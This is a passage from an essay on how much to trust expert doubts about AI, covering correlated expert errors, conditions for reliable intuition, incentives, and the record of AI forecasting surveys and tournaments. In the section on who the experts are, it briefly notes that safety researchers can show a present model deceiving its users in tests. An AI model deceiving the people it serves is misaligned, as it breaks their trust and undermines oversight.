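where d is the majority's lead. At 60%, a vote of eight to three has a ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A vote of 361 to 114, which is how the AAAI poll would have split if all 475 people had answered the question about AGI, has a ratio of about 10⁴³. No poll could justify that much confidence, so at least one of the premises must be badly wrong for groups like this.

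One problem is the assumption that a judge has a single success rate. Someone who dismissed all 1,200 proposals in the previous section's invented table would be right 92% of the time, but the dismissals would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and so carry no information.

The larger problem is the premise of independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated" and blame for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They prove that, under premises they find easier to defend, large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In a later chapter, *Jury Theorems*, they also argue that competence and independence are in tension. This could happen in AI, because researchers become competent by reading the same papers, running the same standard tests and talking to one another, all of which can give them the same blind spots.

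### Shared sources of opinion

A standard result in statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose each of n experts estimates some quantity, and their errors all have the same variance, σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a variance of σ²/n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical, the variance of the average is

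σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

A smaller group of independent experts would do equally well if it had

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

members. This is the effective number of experts. For 475 experts with r = 0.2, it is 475 / 95.8, or about five.

| Correlation of errors | 11 experts count as | 475 experts count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 475 |
| 0.05 | 7.3 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however large the group gets. At r = 0.2, doubling a survey from 475 people to 950 would raise the effective number only from 4.96 to 4.98. Finding a few people who had studied the question in some other way would be far more useful.

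The formula holds exactly only if the experts' errors are equally large and their estimates get equal weight. It applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a guide for a vote or a multiple-choice survey. The correlation is between errors, not answers, so two astronomers who predict the same eclipse don't necessarily share a mistake. The 0.2 is only an illustration, because measuring r for long-range views about AI would require many such views that could already be checked.

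Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time and split four to one give a likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4, instead of 10⁴³. Doubt of that strength would lower a claim's probability from 20% to about 7%, which is a sizeable change but far from conclusive.

Copying is the extreme case. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are then no better as evidence than the guru alone, even though every follower is exactly as reliable as he is. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. If experts X and Y both accept a claim, the likelihood ratio of their agreement is the ratio for X's opinion alone, multiplied by

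P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the claim is true) / P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the claim is false).

If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether the claim is true or false, this factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This can happen even if Y doesn't always agree with X. Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a ratio of 2, and Y echoes X 70% of the time whether or not X is right. The ratio for both together is still 2. But if Y checks X's reasons, and agrees in 90% of the cases where X was right to accept the claim and 60% of those where X was wrong to, the ratio rises to 3.

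An expert who learns from another can still add evidence if they would have had some chance of catching the other's mistake. Goldman describes two ways to have that chance. The second expert might use a separate route, such as a different experiment, or might hear the first expert's argument and look for flaws that the first never considered. Goldman thinks it reasonable to expect some of this among scientists, but he also points out that people in one field often take their views from the same third party, even when they don't influence each other.

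In *When experts disagree*, David Coady replies that the principle behind the guru example isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers do add evidence if they choose their leader well. If a hundred capable engineers defer to the same colleague on a question none of them has examined, their choice is a reason to think that she knows the subject, though the hundredth engineer adds much less evidence than the first.

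### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman's main question is how someone without expertise can reasonably trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and other credentials
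- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

Novices struggle to use experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are technical. Goldman thinks they can use them indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more, even if the novice can't judge the answers. He warns that a quick, polished delivery is a much weaker sign, because it may only show practice in debating.

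He also wouldn't advise a novice to side with the larger group automatically. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, the biologists might be more reliable and more independent of one another. Credentials have a related weakness because they partly measure agreement with the field. The people who award them usually want to see that a student has learned the field's accepted methods and beliefs.

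Track records may be the best evidence of the five, but a novice seems to need expertise to know whether an expert was right. Goldman answers that a question only experts can settle now can become one that anyone can settle later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and check. The same is true of many claims about AI capabilities. Predicting whether a system will be able to translate a novel or repair a program takes expertise, but once the system exists, a bilingual reader or the program's user can check. A vague doubt, such as that AI will never "really understand" anything, doesn't become easier to check with time, so the person who voices it never acquires a track record.

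### When experience produces skill

Experts often have no track record on the exact question, and a novice then has to judge whether they could have acquired the relevant skill at all. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein addressed this problem in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were impressively good, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting such judgements. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

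Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive, from signs they couldn't at first put into words. People who pick individual stocks don't meet them, because if public information reliably predicted a share's value, the price would already have changed. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same class. They cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible, but that may be too strong, since bad methods could also explain the result.

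Confidence doesn't make a judgement reliable when the two conditions aren't met. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments were nearly worthless, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate.

Skill in one task also often fails to carry over to related tasks. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. It is particularly misleading because professionals themselves find it hard to see where their skill ends.

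Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Doubts about a technology can be self-fulfilling in a milder way, if funders believe the doubters and nobody tries the method. Conversely, if people take precautions after a warning, the harm may never come and the warning will look mistaken.

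These conditions apply to intuitive judgement, and an argument may be good even if its author has had no feedback of this kind. A physicist doesn't need years of practice with failed perpetual motion machines to reject a new one, because the conservation of energy rules them all out. But when an expert says that AI "just won't" do something for decades, without giving an argument that others can check, the reliability of the doubt depends on the expert's opportunities to learn.

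### Dissent and unanimity

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a few dissenters often make the majority's view more credible, because unanimity is what we would expect if everyone had simply joined the majority. He mentions N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced in the early twentieth century. Several French colleagues then reported seeing N-rays too, although they don't exist.

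In Dellsén's example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. The layperson thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, in which nearly all the other 49 just adopt the majority view. Otherwise those 49 judge independently, and each has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The theory gets the most support when 95 of the 100 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, the support is only about as strong as if 86 did.

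Independent experts would rarely be unanimous even about a true theory. The chance that all 49 accept it is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%, while the chance that exactly 44 do is about 18%. Suppose that groupthink produces unanimity 30% of the time and a split of exactly 95 to 5 only 3% of the time (both figures are invented). A 95 to 5 split is then about 600 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, while unanimity is only about three times as likely.

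Dellsén offers the example only as an illustration and doesn't claim that dissent always helps. He excludes matters such as the shape of the Earth, on which there is no reason to think that scientists might be wrong. But the ratio of about 600 depends on a questionable assumption, that experts who don't defer to each other would almost never agree on a false theory. They might all be missing the same fact, as physicists were before they knew about fission. A few dissenters are good evidence that the experts aren't conforming blindly, but much weaker evidence that they aren't all missing the same fact. If there were even a 1% chance of a false theory winning exactly 95 votes because of such a gap in knowledge, the ratio would fall to about 18.

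Dellsén's earlier paper, *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, makes a similar argument about disagreement on other questions in the same field. Some people distrust climate scientists because the scientists have argued with each other about whether warming paused. Dellsén replies that a group which argues so much evidently doesn't agree easily, so there is more reason to trust what it does agree on. The argument works if experts are more likely to disagree about the other questions when their shared view is justified than when it isn't. That is plausible where low standards of evidence would have led them to agree on everything.

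AI researchers argue openly about dates, methods and dangers, so this argument would lend some support to a doubt that nearly all of them shared. The 76% in the AAAI poll is too low, because Dellsén's argument is about agreement among all or nearly all experts. A minority of about a quarter is large enough that a novice should want to know their reasons.

*Should We Aim for Consensus?* argues that a scientific conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that deliberation improves when it includes a minority the others can't dismiss. By this standard, agreement in a survey of people who have never had to answer one another's objections is weaker evidence than the same level of agreement after a serious debate.

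*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of a book that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that the disagreement is a sign of an immature field and should not reassure us. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work that led to modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. By contrast, the page supposes that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic.

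The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is unfair. By the time of the Manhattan Project, physicists understood fission well enough to build a bomb, whereas in 1939 Fermi and Szilard disagreed about whether a chain reaction was likely. Also, if nobody understands these systems well, that is a reason to give less weight to both Hinton's personal estimate that AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone and LeCun's dismissal of the risk. The page does tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

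### Who the experts on AI are

Kahneman and Klein's conditions are a reason to ask what each group has had a chance to learn. The groups people usually call AI experts get prompt feedback on quite different questions.

| Group | Prompt feedback on | Little or no feedback on |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | whether a change to a model improves its test results | when AGI will arrive, and its effects on society |
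| Forecasters | questions that resolve within months or a few years | developments decades away |
| Cognitive scientists | how people reason, and whether an experiment measures what it should | whether tests made for people mean the same for machines |
| Safety researchers | whether present systems misbehave or their safeguards fail | whether future systems would cause a catastrophe |

When the doubt is about a method, machine-learning researchers' views deserve the most weight, because they can train a small model and learn within days whether an idea worked. Academic researchers usually can't see companies' unreleased work, though they may know more about methods the companies have neglected. Neither academics nor company staff have had repeated feedback on long-range forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

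Forecasters, by contrast, have plenty of practice on scored questions but often know little about how a model works. They tend to use base rates and trends, which help when the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. A simple trend line could have a similar advantage over an AI expert's hunch, mostly because it is consistent. But Kahneman and Klein add that a rule must be unlikely to go out of date, which is hard to guarantee in AI.

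Cognitive scientists are most useful for judging a reported result. They have long studied children and animals that seemed to understand a task but had found a shortcut, so they know which controls to ask for. This experience doesn't make them experts on what engineers will build next.

When experts doubt that AI is dangerous, whose opinion is most relevant depends on the harm. Safety researchers can show that a present model deceives its users in a test, but predicting a catastrophe from that result also requires claims about future systems, companies and governments. Security specialists know better than most AI researchers whether a given program could break into a bank's computers. Nobody has a trained intuition about human extinction, because nobody gets repeated feedback on it. A safety researcher who finds it likely and a machine-learning researcher who finds it absurd can therefore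 offer only arguments.

There may therefore be no one who is an expert on the whole claim. If a risk claim depends on a capability, a date and a failure of safeguards, it makes sense to ask different people about each part rather than poll one profession about the whole claim.

### Selection and incentives

People also choose their professions partly because of what they already believe. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers think AI is extremely dangerous, and that half of these go into safety research, compared with 2% of the other 900. The safety field will then have 68 members, of whom 50, or 74%, came in believing in the danger. A poll would find alarm among safety researchers to be more than seven times as common as among AI researchers in general, even if nobody had learned anything from working on safety. (These numbers are invented.)

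Doubters can also be self-selected. Researchers who expect scaling to succeed have good reason to join a company that has the computers for it, and those who prefer other methods have more reason to stay at a university. A poll of academics will then include more sceptics about scaling, and a poll of company staff more believers, partly because of who chose to work in each place. Either group may still be right, just as people may enter safety research because they have seen good evidence of danger. Views that people came to after joining are more informative, especially if they can say what changed their minds.

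Money and reputation add to the problem. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of that gap might be due to companies choosing to study more promising drugs, rather than to bias. But the gap is still a good reason to discount a sponsor's praise, and to take notice when a sponsored study is unfavourable.

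Staff at AI companies gain from bold claims about what AI can do, because these claims attract investors, customers and recruits, and can raise the value of shares the staff hold. It is less clear how claims about risk affect their interests. A warning can make a product sound powerful, but it can also bring regulation and frighten customers, so staff could have reason to exaggerate some dangers and play down others. Safety researchers depend on donors and employers who think the danger is serious, and a researcher who concluded that it was negligible might have to find another career.

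Critics have incentives too. A well-known sceptic gets invitations, readers and book contracts for being sceptical, and may lose them by conceding that a system works. Academics who have spent decades on a rival method would like their colleagues and funders to believe that the popular one is about to fail. One person can also have conflicting incentives. When LeCun argued that scaling up LLMs wouldn't produce human-level AI, his employer, Meta, was building LLMs, which makes his doubt more credible, but he was also promoting his own alternative. Hinton's warnings reflect badly on the technology he helped create, but they have also brought him a large audience.

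Goldman thinks a field-wide bias is harder for outsiders to deal with than an individual's financial interest. A research community may exaggerate its evidence to compete for funds, and consulting more of its members will then only produce more of the same exaggeration. This bias raises r. The best remedy is to ask people whose interests differ. If company engineers, academic critics and safety researchers all doubted that a system could do something, no single incentive would explain their agreement.

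### When expert doubt deserves heavy weight

Few doubts about AI will meet all of these conditions, but each one that a doubt meets makes it stronger evidence:

- The experts' skill covers the exact claim they doubt, because skill at building models doesn't automatically extend to predicting dates or social effects.
- They have had prompt feedback on similar questions, or they give an argument that others can check, because confidence alone is a poor sign of accuracy.
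- They have accepted similar claims that proved true, because people who doubt everything would have doubted this claim whether or not it was true.
- They reached their doubts by different routes, because people who share a source are likely to share its mistakes.
- Colleagues could dissent without much cost and have tried to refute the doubt, because agreement under pressure may be mere conformity.
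- The doubt runs against the experts' interests, or people with opposing interests share it, because self-interest is then a poor explanation for it.

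## How accurate have experts been when they put their doubts about AI in numbers?

Since 2016, researchers have collected thousands of forecasts about AI that give a probability or a date, and many of the dates have now passed. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests. In the best-known failed predictions about jobs and self-driving cars, however, people overestimated what AI would do.

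### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed leading AI researchers by email, and 352 replied. They estimated the year by which AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and winning at poker. In 2023 Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six had come later or were overdue, so the researchers showed no bias in either direction. The only result outside their 90% range was for Angry Birds, where AI still couldn't beat the best human players. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

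When Grace repeated the questions in summer 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones were reached, all earlier than the median forecast, and eight of them fell outside the 90% range. Some had happened before the survey went out. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for AI playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

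Alexander suspects that many respondents weren't really forecasting. Asked about a fairly hard task, a researcher may answer "five to ten years" in any year because that sounds reasonable. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, halfway between the six years expected if everyone answered this way and the zero expected if everyone kept to their original dates. If Alexander is right, the 2016 researchers did well partly because progress happened to match their habit, and the habit failed when progress sped up. A good record over one period is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

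### The forecasting tournaments

People with proven forecasting records were no better at predicting AI test scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was about 13%, but the best system scored about 50%.

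Later accounts disagree about who was furthest off. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and continued to do so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the experts were further off than the forecasters. In both accounts, experts and forecasters underestimated progress.

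The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a better comparison, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran it over four months in 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages: participants worked alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's reasoning. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

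By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
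| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four questions were unrelated, multiplying the superforecasters' figures would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for all four results together. But faster progress in language models would raise all four results at once, so the combined chance could have been nearly as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four figures. By the formula for shared errors in the last section, four questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.6 independent ones. The table is good evidence that both groups, especially the superforecasters, badly misjudged the pace of language models, but much weaker evidence that they would misjudge other things about AI.

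Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Both groups were much too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Their advantage on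 AI might therefore come as much from general optimism about technology as from knowledge of the field.

Individuals in either group also failed to beat the simple methods of predicting no change or continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours these methods. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median showed no sign of beating a forecast that continued the trend. Experts who expect a trend in AI to break should therefore have to explain what will cause the break.

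### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in 2025 and should last three years. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), monthly surveys track the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters.

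In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

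A reader commented below the article that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than those models had collectively. With so few problems, luck also matters more. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and companies test many models. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole error, but the result is less dramatic than "five years early" suggests.

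The panel's forecasts of time horizons have also started to look low. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures these horizons on software tasks. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted what the longest horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. When the survey began, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

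The median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters were slightly above that figure, so they haven't yet been proved wrong, but the record still had more than seven months to rise. METR has also warned that its tasks are too short to measure the strongest models reliably, so the final figure may be hard to determine.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. For FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, he had predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he had a reason to find that doubters did badly, but he also judges his own forecasts to have been too slow. He gives the end-2025 score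 on LiveCodeBench Pro as 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15 instead of five, but the experts' 14% is too low either way.

Superforecasters haven't always been the most doubtful group. The panel also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. ForecastBench is a test that compares AI forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute announced AI's probable parity with skilled forecasters in July 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question,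 a difference that was far from statistically significant. Parity falls short of beating superforecasters, so the event the panel forecast may not have happened yet. Of the three dates, the public's 2033 looks the most likely to be too late.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's most quotable early result was badly reported at first. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute first presented this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

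A predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might give her a 90% chance of winning. Now suppose one expert is certain that AI progress will be mixed, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both might answer 23%, but the first gives no chance to the very fast progress that worries the second.

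The blogger titotal explained the error in detail and discussed it with the Forecasting Research Institute, which revised its report and its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. According to the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

Critics also objected that the slow scenario wasn't slow, since it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours. Respondents who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors answered that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so the slow one covered anything slower and the rapid one covered anything faster. That is a fair reading of the question, but choosing from a list that starts so high may still have raised people's expectations.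 Neither objection affects the forecasts of benchmark scores, for which respondents gave a number that anyone could check.

### Predictions that expected too much

Experts have long predicted too much from AI, starting with people who helped to create the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had just co-written one of the first programs to prove theorems, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Life magazine later quoted him as expecting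 a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

Simon and Minsky understood the technology. They had watched early programs succeed at tasks that seemed to need intelligence, such as proving theorems, and assumed the rest would be no harder. But seeing and walking, which people find easy, turned out to be among the hardest things to program.

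In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. This claim is far more defensible, but it doesn't support his advice about training, because a hospital with very good image-reading software still needs radiologists to talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses.

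Something similar happened with self-driving cars. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, said in 2016 that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he promised a million self-driving taxis for the following year. Neither happened. But Waymo, a rival, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several cities. Anyone who concluded from Musk's failed predictions that driverless taxis weren't coming would also have been wrong.

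Heads of AI companies have continued to name early dates. Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, marks that prediction as missed, along with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. It counts four misses among five settled predictions, and the only hit is the Olympiad gold medal. But the site chooses the most prominent predictions, so, like the hand-picked stories about Rutherford, it can't show how often such predictions fail. Todd is more generous to company leaders and thinks that anyone who had expected their six-month promises to take between six and 18 months would have done well over the past year and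 a half. That may be true of products and test scores, but the same allowance wouldn't have made Simon's or Minsky's predictions correct.

### METR's trial with software developers

The best-measured case of excessive optimism about AI comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, while economics experts predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

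Even afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They had done the work themselves, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

The trial covered a small group of programmers, who used AI tools from early 2025 on projects they knew so well that their knowledge was hard to improve on. It didn't show that AI slows down programmers in general, although people often cited it that way. METR started a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. For programmers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

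Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, and METR warned that the new data were unreliable for another reason. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without it. If AI helped most on those tasks, the estimates understate how much it speeds programmers up. METR thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but it can't say by how much. Sceptics who still quote the 19% as a current figure are using a result from tools that programmers have since replaced.

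### Why test scores and real effects can surprise in opposite directions

Forecasters can easily misread a benchmark because its scores rarely rise in a straight line. Suppose a system's odds of solving a typical problem become four times as high every year. Starting from 2%, its yearly scores will be about 8%, 25%, 57% and 84%. Someone who saw the score go from 2% to 8% and added another six points a year would expect 20% in the third year, when the score would actually be 57%. Todd thinks he made this mistake in some of his early forecasts. He was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one.

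AI companies also have strong reasons to raise the scores that people watch. A benchmark consists of clear problems with answers a computer can check, which makes it a good target for training as well as a good test. Angry Birds offered neither a large market nor much prestige, which may partly explain why so many predictions that AI would soon master it were wrong.

The effect of AI on work depends on much more than a score. If AI speeds up a fraction f of someone's work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, the person's total output rises by a factor of

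1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Suppose a radiologist spends 40% of the day reading images, and AI makes this part ten times faster. The radiologist can then do about 1.6 times as much work. Even if reading images took no time at all, the radiologist could do only about 1.7 times as much. An enormous improvement on a test of image reading can therefore produce a modest change in a hospital, and lower costs may lead doctors to order more scans. A forecaster who predicts job losses directly from test scores will overestimate them.

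But some real-world forecasts have been too low, and others have been right. Todd reports that most panellists expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

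Sales and use can grow quickly while the benefits lag behind, because customers may pay for a tool before they know how much it helps them, as METR's programmers would have done. Klement on Investing's *High hopes* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they reported that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% over the previous three years and expected it to add 1.4% over the next three. Executives' guesses are a rough measure of productivity, and most of the first three years came before the strongest current systems, but the forecast can be checked in 2029.

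Experts' doubts about AI test scores have a poor recent record, while their doubts about rapid effects on jobs and productivity have a better one. But this evidence comes from a few years of unusually fast progress. AI forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s were much too high, even for narrow tasks such as chess.

### How the expected date of human-level AI has moved

AI Impacts also asks researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", which its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. A separate question asks when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply.

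| Survey | Analysed responses | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts collected its latest survey answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the survey went to 19,874 email addresses and drew 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts found people to survey through conferences and journals where those companies now publish less.

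An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates in the two right-hand columns should be close, but in 2024 they were 56 years apart. Some respondents may think that doing a whole job requires more than doing each of its parts, but even the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure what explains a gap that large. The forecasts for milestones are also inconsistent with the forecast for all tasks. In the 2023 survey, the median for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the 2024 survey it was about 2054, Todd reports. That is 12 years after the date by which machines are forecast to have an even chance of doing every task better than people, even though mathematics is one of those tasks.

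OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its AI had solved one of these prize problems, the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians may need years to check the proof. If it holds, the researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late.

The date for every task has moved earlier in each new survey, by 19 years in all. If forecasters are using their evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year already has a reason to move it now. Three moves in the same direction suggest that respondents may have reacted too slowly, but don't prove it, since surprises can come in a row and the people answering also changed. It would be a mistake to subtract more years on the assumption that the next survey will move the same way.

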